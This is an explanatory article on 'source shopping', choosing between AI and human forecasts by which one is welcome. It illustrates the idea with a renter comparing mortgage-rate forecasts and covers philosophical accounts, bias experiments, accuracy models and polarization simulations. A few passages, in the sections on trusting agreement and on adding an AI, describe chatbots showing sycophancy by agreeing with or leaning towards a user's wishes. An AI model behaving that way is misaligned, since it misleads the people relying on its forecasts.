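# Source shopping: choosing between AI and human forecasts by which one is preferred

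## What it means to shop for a forecast

Source shopping is choosing whose forecast to adopt based on what it predicts rather than on evidence that the source is reliable. Economists, doctors and pollsters have long offered rival predictions, and AI chatbots now add another on almost any question within seconds. Philosophers, psychologists and economists have each studied parts of the habit, mostly under other names and mostly with human sources.

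A hypothetical renter wants to buy a house in 2027 and hopes mortgage rates will be low by then. In October 2026, economists at Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company that buys home loans from US lenders, forecast an average 30-year mortgage rate of 7.5% for every quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Fannie Mae Raises 2027 U.S. Mortgage Rate Forecast to 7.5%* (2026). The renter then asks a chatbot, whose answer, also invented for this example, is 6.5%. She bases her budget on the chatbot's rate, which makes the monthly payment on a $300,000 loan about $200 lower than it would be at 7.5%.

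Her choice alone doesn't show whether she shopped for a forecast. She may have noticed that Fannie Mae's figure for 2027 was 6.7% only a month earlier and concluded that its economists are guessing. She may also know something about the chatbot's record on interest rates. But if she would have gone with the economists had they forecast 6.5% and the chatbot 7.5%, she picked the chatbot for its number.

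She could have found different forecasts without the chatbot. In July the same company expected 6.3%, as Martinez (2026) reported in *Budget for 6.3% rates through 2027, Fannie Mae warns*. In December the property site Realtor.com forecast about 6.9%, which the trade journalist Liezel Once (2026) reported to mortgage brokers in *Mortgage rates near 6.9% to cap 2027 gains for homebuyers*. A determined optimist could therefore find a respectable economist to support a budget based on almost any rate between 6.3% and 7.5%, if she overlooked the forecasts' dates. An AI system might make this worse by adding another number to pick from, or better by adding a good forecast that she would otherwise never have seen.

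### Contessa's account

In *Shopping for Experts*, the philosopher Gabriele Contessa (2022) gives an account of how people shop among human experts. His short summary, Contessa (2022), says that people shop for experts when they select a supposed expert "because they tell us what we want to hear", whatever the evidence about the expert's credibility or the correctness of the opinion. Contessa counts someone as an expert if some people regard them as one, so the term includes quacks. By the same reasoning, it would include a chatbot for a user who treats it as an authority.

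He distinguishes several kinds of shopper. Cynical shoppers have little interest in whether the opinion is right. A defence lawyer who hires the one forensic scientist willing to dispute the prosecution's evidence is shopping cynically, and she may mislead the jurors. An estate agent who shows clients the 6.5% forecast because it helps close a sale would be doing the same. Wishful shoppers do care about the truth. A cancer patient who dreads chemotherapy and turns to a healer promising a cure without side effects badly wants the healer to be right, but she ignores the evidence on whether he is. She bears most of the harm herself, and often she doesn't realise that she is shopping.

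In a footnote, Contessa adds the overconfident shopper, such as a first-year economics student who dismisses a professional economist based on an introductory course. Contessa admits that observers can't easily tell overconfident shopping from wishful shopping, because the two differ in motive and one person can have both motives.

Assisted shopping differs from the other categories because it concerns who does the picking. A news channel, political party or think tank chooses experts for its audience, who may believe they are seeing a fair cross-section of opinion. The assistant can be cynical or wishful. A chatbot that collected economists' forecasts from the web and gave its user the most pleasant one would also fit the description, although Contessa's examples are all people and organisations.

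The renter, if she is shopping, is a wishful shopper. She will pay whatever the rate turns out to be, so she has every reason to want an accurate forecast. Contessa suspects that everyone shops wishfully more often than they would like to admit, but he offers only arguments and cases, with no measurements.

### Whether outsiders can check

Contessa expects the most shopping in fields that another philosopher, C. Thi Nguyen, calls cognitive islands. In these fields, only experts can directly judge the results, and laypeople can't judge them indirectly through successes in a related field that is easier to assess. Nuclear physics isn't a cognitive island because, although laypeople can't verify the half-life of uranium-235, they know that nuclear bombs work.

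Weather forecasting is not an island, because anybody can check a forecast of a sharp drop in temperature by going outside the next day. Contessa argues that macroeconomics probably is one. Many of its public predictions are too vague to be proved wrong. The public can't observe core inflation and has to rely on economists' estimates of it. A prediction of 2% inflation also assumes, usually without saying so, that other things stay equal, and they seldom do. If enough people believe the prediction and raise their prices, they can help make it come true. Economists also go on disagreeing after the event, as they did about the causes of the 2008 financial crisis, so people on each side could keep the experts they had started with. A voter may therefore never find out that a favourite economist was wrong, whereas a patient usually notices eventually when a treatment fails.

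The mortgage rate falls in between. The renter will learn the 2027 rate to the second decimal, but only once, and after she has made her plans. Contessa mostly sets such cases aside. He writes that, in theory, people should choose experts wisely when their own money is at stake, but he cites the victims of dishonest financial advisers as a reason to doubt it.

Contessa also notes that laypeople can check only plain weather forecasts this way. One day's weather can't show whether "a 70% chance of rain" was accurate. Researchers score such forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the economists put the chance of an average rate below 7% at 20%, and the chatbot puts it at 70%. If the rate is 7% or higher, the economists score 0.2² = 0.04 and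 the chatbot 0.7² = 0.49. If it is below 7%, the economists score 0.8² = 0.64 and the chatbot 0.3² = 0.09. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time. A forecaster who believes the chance is p gets the best expected score by stating p, so the score encourages honesty.

A single outcome is weak evidence of which source forecasts better. Suppose the true chance was 30%. The economists were then much closer, and their expected score is better (0.22 against the chatbot's 0.37), yet the chatbot would still score better three times in ten. Over ten separate questions just like this one, it would score better overall about 15% of the time, and over fifty, about 1%. Outcome feedback, meaning that people learn what happened and can check a source against it, therefore restrains shopping only when there is enough of it, and a house buyer gets very little.

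### Two reasons to like a forecast

The preferred forecast is the one a person likes best, which can be because it predicts an outcome she wants or because it matches what she already believes. Often the same forecast does both, since people tend to expect what they hope for. But a renter who hopes for 6.5% and expects 7.5% could like the chatbot's forecast because she wants it to be true, or the economists' because it matches what she expects.

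Psychologists distinguish desirability bias, which is judging an outcome more likely because one wants it, from confirmation bias, which is seeking or favouring information that agrees with what one already believes, whether or not it is welcome. Tappin, van der Leer and McKay (2017), in *The Heart Trumps the Head*, point out that experiments often confound the two because people mostly believe pleasant things about themselves and their futures, so good news usually confirms their beliefs and bad news usually contradicts them.

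The 2016 US presidential election let researchers separate what people wanted from what they expected, because many supporters of Donald Trump expected Hillary Clinton to win. In one study, 900 Americans, about half of whom wanted one candidate and expected the other, each read a passage on polls that favoured either Clinton or Trump. They moved further towards the polls when these favoured the candidate they wanted, regardless of who they had expected to win. There was little sign of confirmation bias. People moved more towards polls that contradicted their expectation, though largely because many had started near the end of the scale and had no room to become more confident. The study is good evidence that hope affects people's forecasts separately from their prior expectations, but weaker evidence about source shopping, since nobody in it chose between sources.

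Hoping for 6.5% is no evidence for 6.5%, but agreement with your own judgement can be evidence. Jaquiery and Yeung (2024) explain why in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*. If two people judge independently and both do better than chance, their answers tend towards the truth and differ because of their separate mistakes, so a more accurate adviser will agree with you more often. In one task, participants judged which of two boxes held more dots and were right about 71% of the time. An adviser who was right on 80% of trials agreed with them on 62.6%, and one who was right on 60% agreed on 54.2%. With no other information, it is sensible to favour the adviser who agrees with you more.

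Relying on agreement stops being sensible when the judgements aren't independent. Agreement means much less when sources have high error correlation, meaning they are often wrong in the same direction on the same questions. It means less still if the source adjusts to its listener, as AI systems do when they show sycophancy, the tendency to agree with, flatter or supply arguments for the user's own view. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found sycophancy in AI advice.

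### Where preference can enter

A preference can bend the result at several points, and an experiment that looks at one of them can miss the others.

Preference can affect which source a person consults. A renter may ask a chatbot because she expects it to be encouraging. Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019) found in *Epistemic spillovers* that people turned to politically like-minded advisers on tasks that had nothing to do with politics, even when other advisers were more accurate. In the experiments in *Hedonism as a motive for information search*, people who sought pleasant information formed rosier beliefs, and were more confident in them than people whose beliefs rested on better information.

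The renter's choice of when to stop searching can also bias her, even if she distrusts none of her sources. If the chatbot had answered 7.5%, she might have gone on to look up Realtor.com, but it answered 6.5%, so she stopped. Similarly, patients seek a second medical opinion more often after bad news than after good. But as Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot (2019) note in *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*, a dire diagnosis is often also a rare one, and doubting a rare diagnosis is reasonable.

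Their experiment removes the problem. Eighty-four people watched televisions and telephones go by on a conveyor belt and judged which kind of factory they were in. Each had "invested" in one kind and earned a bonus if they were in it, whatever they answered. Correct answers earned money separately. Participants stopped looking sooner when they concluded they were in the profitable factory. They mistook the unprofitable factory for the profitable one 31% of the time, and made the opposite mistake 25% of the time.

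Preference can also change how much weight each forecast gets. The usual tool here is the judge-advisor design, in which a person gives an estimate, sees advice and then gives a final estimate. The weight of advice is the distance the person moved divided by the distance to the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. Suppose the renter's first guess is 7.0%. If she sees the economists' 7.5% and moves to 7.1%, the weight is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If she sees the chatbot's 6.5% instead and moves to 6.75%, the weight is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. Both forecasts were half a point from her guess, but she moved two and a half times as far toward the welcome one. An average weight is ambiguous, because a mean of 0.25 can come from everyone moving a quarter of the way or from a quarter of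 the people adopting the advice outright while the rest ignore it.

Researchers can use the same measure for attitudes to machines. Algorithm aversion is relying less on advice from an algorithm than on equally good or worse human advice. Algorithm appreciation is relying more on advice when people believe it comes from an algorithm. Researchers can look for either by giving people identical advice under a human label and an AI label, as Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) did in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*

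Last, people repeat a forecast to others, as when the renter tells her partner "they're saying six and a half". Contessa remarks that social media users tend to share the stories that suit their side and so, without necessarily intending to, filter out the rest for everyone who gets news through them. In the same way, the renter's wishful thinking becomes assisted shopping for her partner.

### What a study has to vary

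Suppose researchers show 100 hopeful buyers the economists' forecast of 7.5% and the chatbot's forecast of 6.5%, and 60 choose the chatbot. That could be algorithm appreciation or source shopping, and the researchers can't tell which from this result alone. They need a second group, for whom the economists forecast 6.5% and the chatbot 7.5%. Say 30 of 100 choose the chatbot there. The 30-point drop in the chatbot's share when its forecast is the unwelcome one is the sign of shopping. Its average share across the two groups is 45%, so if anything these buyers lean slightly towards economists, although the first group alone would have suggested that they preferred the chatbot.

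The sources' reliability has to stay fixed across the swap. Jaquiery and Yeung managed this by using computer-generated advisers whose accuracy and rate of agreement they could set separately. Participants leaned towards advisers who agreed with them when they got no outcome feedback, but when they got feedback and had to choose between an accurate adviser and an agreeing one, they overwhelmingly chose the accurate one. The participants were judging which of two boxes held more dots and had no reason to hope for either answer, so these experiments isolate the effect of agreement from that of hope.

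Trust ratings are less direct evidence of shopping for a forecast. Güngör, Ballantyne and Celniker (2026), in *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople's judgments of expertise*, found that whether a researcher agreed with participants about abortion affected their trust more than twice as much as the researcher's qualifications did. UC Irvine's *Why we choose the wrong expert on purpose* presents this as people shopping for experts who already agree with them, but each participant rated only one researcher and didn't have to choose between experts.

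Even a proper swap leaves the difficulty that a person can be right to judge a source by its forecast. Imagine a source that is either always right or always wrong, with even odds, and a renter who thinks it 80% likely that rates will end below 7%. If the source predicts "below 7%", she should now think it 80% likely that the source is always right. *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* shows that, in a natural model of belief, anyone who engages in motivated reasoning (reasoning steered by the conclusion a person wants to reach) ends up with exactly the same beliefs as some unmotivated person with different starting beliefs. So comparing how two political camps react to the same news can't reveal a motive. *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* similarly concludes that the findings on climate opinion fit equally well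 with people who want the truth but disagree about which sources are credible.

In *The Fake News Effect*, the economist Michael Thaler (2020) tested whether people trust a source more when they like its message. He first asked people for a number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. A source that was either always true or always false then told them that the answer was above or below that number. By their own estimates both were equally likely, so the message gave them no information about which kind of source had sent it. Yet on nine political topics, about 1,000 Americans rated a message 9 percentage points more likely to be true news when it suited their party. Thaler considered whether people might have misreported their initial number, and judged this unlikely to explain the result.

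For the renter, a researcher would first ask for her midpoint, then place the two forecasts at equal distances on either side of it and toss a coin to decide which source gives which. This works exactly only if her uncertainty is symmetrical, which the researcher would have to check. It would also help to assign hopes at random, because people who already hope for low rates may differ from everyone else in what they know about mortgages. The researcher could do this by paying some participants if rates fall and others if they rise, much as Gesiarz and colleagues did with their factories.

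## Models of what picking the preferred forecast does to accuracy

How much source shopping reduces accuracy depends heavily on the number of forecasts available, and a simple model gives the exact relationship. Suppose every forecaster is honest and competent. Each forecast equals the true value plus an error, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and variance 1. The shopper wants a high number, has no information of his own, and adopts the highest forecast without adjusting it. The renter, who wants a low mortgage rate, would adopt the lowest, and her errors would on average be the same size as his but in the opposite direction.

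### Choosing against averaging

Averaging independent forecasts divides the mean squared error by the number of forecasts, because their mistakes partly cancel. If a single forecast has an error of 1, averaging two gives 0.5, three gives 0.33 and five gives 0.2.

The shopper's error takes a little more work. With two forecasts, the squared errors of the higher and the lower one always add up to the squared errors of the original pair, which total 2 on average. Since errors are as likely to be positive as negative, the higher and the lower forecast must have the same expected squared error, so each has 1. For larger numbers, Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives the expected value of the highest of n normal draws as an integral. Putting x² in place of x turns it into the shopper's mean squared error:

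n ∫ x² Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx

φ is the density of the normal curve, and Φ(x) is the chance that a draw from it falls below x. The result is 1.28 for three sources and 1.80 for five.

| Number of forecasts | Average error of the highest | Mean squared error of the highest | Mean squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.28 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.80 | 0.20 |

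The second column is the shopper's bias, and its values for two and five sources match those in a University of Washington table. With five sources, the squared bias is 1.35 and the variance adds 0.45, for a mean squared error of 1.80. With two, the shopper's mean squared error is no worse than that of someone who picks a source by tossing a coin. But the shopper's errors tend to lean the same way, so they don't average out over many decisions as the coin-tosser's do.

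If one unit is half a percentage point on a mortgage rate, a buyer who picks the lowest of five forecasts budgets for a rate that is, on average, 0.58 points too low. The average of the five forecasts typically misses by about 0.22 points in either direction.

The least realistic assumption is that the sources' errors are independent. Economists read the same statistics and AI systems learn from much the same text, so their errors overlap, by an amount that forecasting tournaments have measured. Take five sources with an error correlation of 0.8. Each error then has a shared part with variance 0.8 and a separate part with variance 0.2. A shopper who picks the highest forecast gets the shared part plus the highest of the five separate parts, for a mean squared error of 0.8 + 0.2 × 1.80 = 1.16. Averaging gives 0.8 + 0.2/5 = 0.84. Shopping is still worse, but by a factor of 1.4 instead of the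 9 found with independent errors. The more the sources' errors overlap, the less difference either shopping or averaging makes.

### Adding an AI system

Suppose the shopper has one human forecaster with error variance 1 and adds an AI system whose errors also average zero but have variance 0.25, so its typical miss is half as large. The two squared errors total 1.25 on average. By the same symmetry argument, the higher forecast has a mean squared error of half that, 0.625.

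The shopper's error of 0.625 is better than the human's alone (1) but much worse than the AI's alone (0.25). The best possible weighted average has a lower error than either source. It weights each source by its precision, which is one divided by the variance, so the human gets a weight of 0.2 and the AI 0.8, and the error is 0.2² × 1 + 0.8² × 0.25 = 0.20. The shopper misses much of the benefit because he adopts the AI's forecast only when it is the higher one, which is half the time. The symmetry argument didn't assume independent errors, so his error stays at 0.625 however correlated the AI's errors are with the human's.

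The more human forecasts a shopper can choose from, the less he gains from adding an AI, even a perfectly accurate one. Because he prefers the highest forecast, an extra source can only raise his number or leave it unchanged. If he already has five independent human forecasts and adds an AI that is always exactly right, he adopts its answer only when all five humans are too low, which happens one time in 32. To two decimal places, his error is 1.80 with or without the AI.

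The AI may also lean towards the user's wishes, as a sycophantic chatbot might. Say its forecast is one unit too high on average, with the same variance of 0.25. Clark (1961), in *The Greatest of a Finite Set of Random Variables*, published formulas for the higher of two normal variables with different means and variances, and *Expectation Propagation on the Maximum of Correlated Normal Variables* (2009) restates them. For independent sources, the expected square of the higher one simplifies to

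(μ₁² + σ₁²) Φ(k) + (μ₂² + σ₂²) Φ(−k) + (μ₁ + μ₂) a φ(k)

where μ and σ² are each source's average error and variance, a is the square root of σ₁² + σ₂², and k = (μ₁ − μ₂)/a. With the AI as source 1, a is 1.118 and k is 0.894. Φ(k) is 0.814, which is how often the shopper ends up with the AI's forecast, and φ(k) is 0.267. The three terms are 1.25 × 0.814 = 1.018, 1 × 0.186 = 0.186 and 1 × 1.118 × 0.267 = 0.299, which add up to about 1.50.

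The shopper's error is now larger than if he had used only the human's forecasts (1) or only the leaning AI's (1.25). Access to this AI lowers his error, compared with using the human alone, only if its lean is below about 0.64 units. Someone who took the precision-weighted average without knowing about the lean would have an error of 0.8² + 0.2 = 0.84, which is still lower than the human's.

### An adviser whose client also asks an AI

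Human advisers may change what they tell a client who also consults a chatbot. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, model an adviser who wants the client's final estimate to land on a target, which might be the truth or whatever suits the adviser's employer. The client averages her own prior estimate with the advice she receives, weighting each by how precise she thinks it is. With probability p, she also consults a personal AI and includes its answer in the average. The adviser can predict what the AI will answer but doesn't know whether she will ask it.

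The adviser's best recommendation has three parts: the target, a correction for the client's prior, and an adjustment away from the AI's answer. Suppose a mortgage broker believes the rate will be 7.5%. His client's own guess is 7.0%, the AI's answer is 6.5%, she trusts all three equally, and there is a 50% chance that she asks the AI. Under the formula, the broker starts at 7.5%, adds 0.5 percentage points to offset her low guess, and adds another 0.31 to counter the AI's answer. He tells her 8.31%, though he doesn't believe that number. Her final estimate is 7.65% if she doesn't ask the AI and 7.27% if she does. If he had told her 7.5%, her estimate would have been 7.25% without the AI and 7.0% with it.

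The broker pushes harder the more likely she is to ask. As she trusts the AI more, he pushes harder up to a point and then eases off, because he cannot outweigh an AI she trusts almost completely. His remaining loss is zero if she always or never asks, because he can then adjust exactly. It is largest somewhere in between, at p = 0.6 in this example.

The client in this model weights each source by how much she trusts it, regardless of its forecast, so she isn't a source shopper. A client who shops would defeat the broker's strategy. His exaggeration widens the gap between the two forecasts from 1 point to 1.81, but she would still take 6.5%. If he knew that she always took the lower number, he would know that no forecast above 6.5% could change her choice.

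Liu and Sinchaisri also ran a forecasting game with 69 people as part of a university course assignment. The players estimated quantities such as the number of applications to a city grant programme, with preset numbers labelled as advice from an "enterprise AI" and a "personal AI". When players saw both, the weights fitted to their final forecasts were 0.35 on their own first guess, 0.37 on the enterprise AI and 0.28 on the personal AI. The researchers then tried a crude version of the push by placing the enterprise AI's number as far from the true answer as the personal AI's, but on the opposite side. The average error fell from 30.3 to 24.9, but the interval around the difference runs from a fall of 15.4 to a rise of 4.5, so the push may have had no effect. This method also required knowing the true answer in advance, which no real adviser does.

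The assumption of a single probability p fits the game poorly. In the rounds where players had to type a short code to see the personal AI's advice, 20 of the 69 never got it and three got it every time. In the two rounds with the shortest code, 29 people got the advice twice, 28 never and only 12 once. If everyone had had the same chance in each round, about half would have got it once. An adviser who can tell who regularly gets the AI's advice and who never does faces less uncertainty than the model assumes.

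### Crowds with mixed and shared wishes

Shopping can make every member of a crowd less accurate without making the crowd's average less accurate. In the earlier example of two independent forecasts with variance 1, suppose half of a crowd wants a high number and adopts the higher forecast, while the other half wants a low number and adopts the lower one. The crowd's mean is then the average of the two forecasts, which has an error of 0.5, while each member's own error is 1.

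If everyone wants the same outcome, everyone adopts the same forecast, so the crowd's mean is as inaccurate as each member's forecast. Adding more people does not reduce the bias of 0.56.

For divisions between an even split and unanimity, the crowd's error is 0.5 + 0.5(2s − 1)², where s is the share who want the high number. A crowd that splits 60 to 40 has an error of 0.52, barely worse than an even split, and one that splits 80 to 20 has an error of 0.68. With more than two sources, nobody adopts the middle ones, so the crowd's mean is no longer the average of all of them, but an even split still does well. The expected products in Teichroew's *Tables of Expected Values of Order Statistics and Products of Order Statistics* (1956) give an evenly split crowd an error of 0.26 with five sources, compared with 0.20 for the average of all five and 1.80 for each shopper.

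The same holds for an AI that leans towards each user's own wish. If the wishes divide evenly, the leans cancel on average, but each user still has the earlier error of 1.50.

Whether source shopping makes the average forecast less accurate therefore depends on whether people's preferences balance out. Supporters of two evenly matched parties might produce a good average forecast of an election even if most of them chose their pollster because they liked its forecast. But nearly all house buyers want low rates, and nearly everybody wants an epidemic to end soon, so their errors would tend to lean the same way. Even when the average is accurate, the renter could still lose money on her own mortgage if she chose a bad forecast.

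### Stopping when the news is good

A renter who updates her beliefs correctly doesn't end up too optimistic on average, even if she looks for another forecast only after bad news.

Suppose someone hopes rates will end up below 7% and thinks it 50% likely that they will. Each source she asks predicts "below" or "above" and is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. She stops if the first source predicts "below", which happens half the time and raises her belief to 70%. If it predicts "above", her belief drops to 30% and she asks one more source. That source predicts "below" 42% of the time, which brings her back to 50%, and "above" 58% of the time, which takes her down to about 16%. Her average final belief is 0.50 × 0.70 + 0.21 × 0.50 + 0.29 × 0.155 = 0.50, which is where she started, because she ends up more hopeful more often than she ends up less hopeful, but by a smaller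 amount.

Her habit loses her some information, so her expected Brier score is 0.196, compared with 0.181 if she always asked both sources and 0.21 if she only ever asked one. When rates will be above 7%, she wrongly expects them to be below it 30% of the time, but she makes the opposite mistake only 9% of the time. In the factory experiment by Gesiarz and colleagues, people similarly mistook the unprofitable factory for the profitable one more often than the reverse. Stopping early on good news can produce such a gap, so the gap alone doesn't prove that anyone's beliefs were biased.

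Statisticians call this the problem of optional stopping. Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2018) prove in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* that a Bayesian's final odds depend only on the data she saw, not on her rule for stopping. They also prove that the odds are calibrated whatever the rule, so hypotheses she gives odds of 3 to 1 turn out true three times as often as false. Both results assume that she really holds her starting beliefs and that those beliefs don't depend on when she stops.

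Motivated searching can leave a person better informed. In *Fishing for Good News*, Chen and Heese (2026) model someone who chooses between two options, one of which pays her a bonus. One of the options harms another person, and she can collect free information about which one it is. The bonus leads her to stop sooner when the evidence suggests that the paying option is harmless and to search longer when it suggests the opposite. Chen and Heese also found this pattern in a laboratory experiment. If her current belief is p, and she will stop at either a low belief L or a high belief H, the chance that she stops at H is (p − L)/(H − L), so her average final belief equals p. Chen and Heese show that the bonus can make the other person better off, because without it she might have stopped as soon as she was fairly sure, whereas with it she gives up the bonus only when she is nearly certain that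 the paying option is harmful.

The renter can do the same. Suppose she keeps asking sources, however many it takes, until she is 70% confident that rates will be below 7%. With L near 0 and H at 0.7, she reaches 70% five times in seven. The other two times, she keeps asking until she is practically certain that rates will be above 7%. Her expected Brier score is 0.15, which is better than her expected score from asking only one or two sources.

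These results assume that she counts the bad news. If she instead dismisses every "above" as the work of a bad forecaster and takes the first "below" at face value, then with enough sources she always ends up at 70%, whatever the truth. Her expected score is 0.29, worse than the 0.25 she would get by answering 50% without consulting anyone. Both renters hear the same sources and keep looking for good news, but a chatbot that supplies another forecast within seconds makes the one who counts the bad news more accurate and the one who dismisses it less accurate.

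Giving the unwelcome forecast too little weight is a milder form of the same mistake. With two equally good numerical forecasts, the crowd formula also applies to a single person if s is the weight she puts on the welcome one. Her error is 0.52 at a weight of 60% and 0.68 at 80%, and it reaches 1 only when she ignores the other forecast. Slightly favoring the welcome forecast therefore adds very little error in any one forecast.

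Selectively passing on a forecast can also make other people's beliefs less accurate. Suppose the renter has asked one or two sources, as in the first example, and draws the right conclusion herself. She tells her partner only if a source said "below". He assumes she asked only that source and moves to 70%, but given how she searches, he should move to 64%. If she would have kept asking until a source said "below", he should stay at 50%, because she would have reported a "below" in any case. *The Polarization Paradox* (Campbell, Leister and colleagues, 2025) models people who forward only the political content that suits their leanings. Depending on how these people are connected, only centrist or only extreme content may stay in circulation.

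The Bayesian guarantee also fails if the renter misjudges her sources. Suppose they are no better than coin tosses but she believes that each is right 70% of the time. If she keeps searching, she will always reach 70% confidence in "below", because a long enough run of coin tosses always puts "below" one ahead at some point. *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (2009) similarly warns that when the model behind the calculation is wrong, a researcher may legitimately gather data until a hypothesis is refuted, but shouldn't read the same data as proof of the alternative.

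### Trusting a source because it agrees

*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) gives an economic counterpart to Jaquiery and Yeung's reason for favouring an adviser who agrees with you. In its model, a consumer who doesn't know how good a news source is, and who reasons correctly, will rate it higher when its reports match what she already expected.

Suppose the renter thinks an event is 70% likely. A new source is either 90% accurate or no better than a coin toss, and she considers these equally likely. An accurate source would predict "yes" with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, and a coin-toss source with probability 0.5. After a "yes", the chance that the source is the accurate one is 0.66/(0.66 + 0.5) ≈ 0.57. After a "no", it is 0.34/(0.34 + 0.5) ≈ 0.40. She trusts the source more when it agrees with her, even though she has no stake in the answer and reasons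 correctly.

A source can exploit this by telling her what she expects to hear. If it does so on ten such questions in a row, and she never learns the outcomes, her odds that it is good grow by a factor of 1.32 each time, and she ends up 94% sure of it. A source that knew nothing except her opinions could do this. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, media firms slant their reports towards their customers' beliefs for this reason, and the slant can leave everybody worse off, including the firms. Feedback on outcomes limits the slant. If she then saw that the source was wrong on two further questions, her confidence would fall from 94% to 39%. Gentzkow and Shapiro also conclude that competition between independently owned outlets can reduce the bias.

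Researchers have to account for this effect when they interpret an experiment. Someone who thought the event 30% likely would put the chance of a good source at only 0.40 after the same "yes". At a prior of 90%, the chance of a good source is 0.62 after "yes" and 0.26 after "no". The gap in trust between two people grows as their opposing opinions get stronger, so strong partisans should differ more over sources than moderates do, even if none of them is biased. The gap disappears at a prior of 50%, which is why Thaler placed his messages at each person's own midpoint. Researchers who can't do that can ask for people's priors, calculate the difference in trust that those priors justify, and count only the excess as bias.

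Two further models add innocent explanations for what can look like bias. Henderson and Gebharter, in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, show that people who receive the same evidence can move apart merely because they started with different views of how reliable its sources are. Young, Madsen and De-Wit (2025), in *Belief polarization can be caused by disagreements over source independence*, get a similar result from disagreement over whether sources are independent. A renter who hears "below" from two sources should raise their probability from 50% to 84% if the sources worked separately, but only to 70% if one copied the other. If an experimenter assumes the wrong case, a renter who reasoned well will look biased.

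### From individual trust to opposing camps

If people choose whom to believe by how much they already agree, the effects build up over many conversations. Fredrik Jansson, who studies cultural evolution, and the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi built a mathematical model of this process, which they call source filtering. The agents in the model exchange ideas and filter what they hear by who is speaking, as Stockholm University's *Polarization* (2026) explains. The population soon divides into two camps that disagree on almost everything, according to the Institute for Futures Studies' *How polarized groups form when we care more about who is speaking*. This happens even if the agents start with no group identity or dislike of the other side. The split could explain why someone's view on climate change helps to predict their view on taxes or vaccination, although the subjects have little to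 do with each other. The institute compares the mechanism to collaborative filtering, which streaming services use to recommend films that people with similar tastes have liked.

Source filtering isn't quite the same as source shopping, because someone who filters may reject a welcome claim from a speaker they don't trust. But the two reinforce each other if people trust speakers because they liked what those speakers said before. Source filtering could also help explain why people in the study by Marks and colleagues carried political trust over to unrelated tasks.

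Two earlier simulations show the loss of accuracy more directly. In *Scientific Polarization* (2017), simulated scientists try to find out which of two theories is better, but ignore data from colleagues whose beliefs are too far from their own. Many runs end with one group more than 99% confident in the better theory and a second group that permanently prefers the worse one. The second group doesn't test the better theory and ignores data from those who do. When trust drops steeply enough with differences in belief, almost all runs end this way, even if the better theory is obviously better.

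*Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) adds a second question. Half of the agents begin certain of the truth on the first question and half certain of the opposite, while their opinions on the second are random. The more two agents differ on both questions combined, the less they trust each other, so their opinions on the second question become correlated with their opinions on the first. This split is even more likely when agents treat data from colleagues with very different opinions as evidence for the opposite conclusion.

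When two camps of equal size err equally far in opposite directions, their errors cancel out in an average, as in the crowd of shoppers. But in *Scientific Polarization*, one camp is right and the other is wrong, so the average opinion falls between them and is less accurate than the opinion of the scientists who kept listening.

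## Laboratory experiments on wishful prediction and choice of source

The models describe how accuracy changes if hope makes people favour welcome forecasts. Psychologists have tested for this effect since at least 1951 by giving people a small stake in an outcome they can't influence and asking them to predict it. The experimenter decides who hopes for which outcome, so the hopeful participants can't simply be the ones who know more.

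### Predicting the card that pays

In the marked-card design, the experimenter tells a participant how many cards in a deck are marked and whether drawing a marked card will win or lose money. The participant then predicts whether the drawn card will be marked. The prediction doesn't affect the draw, so the money is no reason to predict one outcome over the other.

*The desirability bias in predictions* (Windschitl, Smith and colleagues, 2010) summarises a 2007 review in which the psychologists Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl pooled experiments on wishful prediction. In all twelve marked-card studies that asked for a yes-or-no prediction, people predicted a marked card more often when it would win them money than when it would lose them money. Rewards for accuracy tended not to shrink this desirability bias. When researchers instead asked how likely an outcome was, the average bias was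 close to zero for games of pure chance, and small but statistically significant for events that don't depend on chance alone, such as contests.

In the older experiments, the person asking for the prediction knew which cards paid and could have hinted at an answer. Windschitl and colleagues instead showed each student what the cards were worth on a computer screen the experimenter couldn't see. Fifteen students worked through 30 decks of ten cards. Between three and seven cards in each deck were marked, and drawing a marked card won a dollar, won nothing or lost a dollar. Every correct prediction earned 25 cents. The students predicted a marked card 69% of the time when it would win a dollar, 50% when it would win nothing and 38% when it would lose a dollar.

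These mistakes cost the students little. With five marked cards out of ten, either prediction was right half the time, so predicting the card they wanted cost nothing, and the bias was largest for those decks. With four marked cards, predicting a marked card earned an average of 10 cents instead of 15. A cautious student had a reason to predict the bad card, because being right would have offset part of the loss.

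Windschitl and colleagues think the students judged the odds realistically but treated the prediction as a guess, and guessed the outcome they hoped for. Alternatively, hope might make the evidence look stronger, or people might demand less evidence before predicting something they want. Under either of these explanations, the bias should be at least about as large for questions of fact, where the evidence is vaguer than a count of cards. So the researchers attached the same dollar stakes to trivia questions, such as whether a blue whale or a lion makes the louder noise. Thirty-nine students chose the paying answer 58% of the time and the costly answer 52% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. People can predict the rarer card without contradicting themselves, because it does sometimes come up, but someone who suspects that the whale is louder would contradict herself by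 answering "lion".

The bias returned with questions so obscure that the students had no basis for an answer, such as which of two unfamiliar men invented the lava lamp. They picked the paying answer 48% of the time and the costly one 31%. However, the difference in bias between the obscure questions and the ordinary ones in that experiment was not statistically significant.

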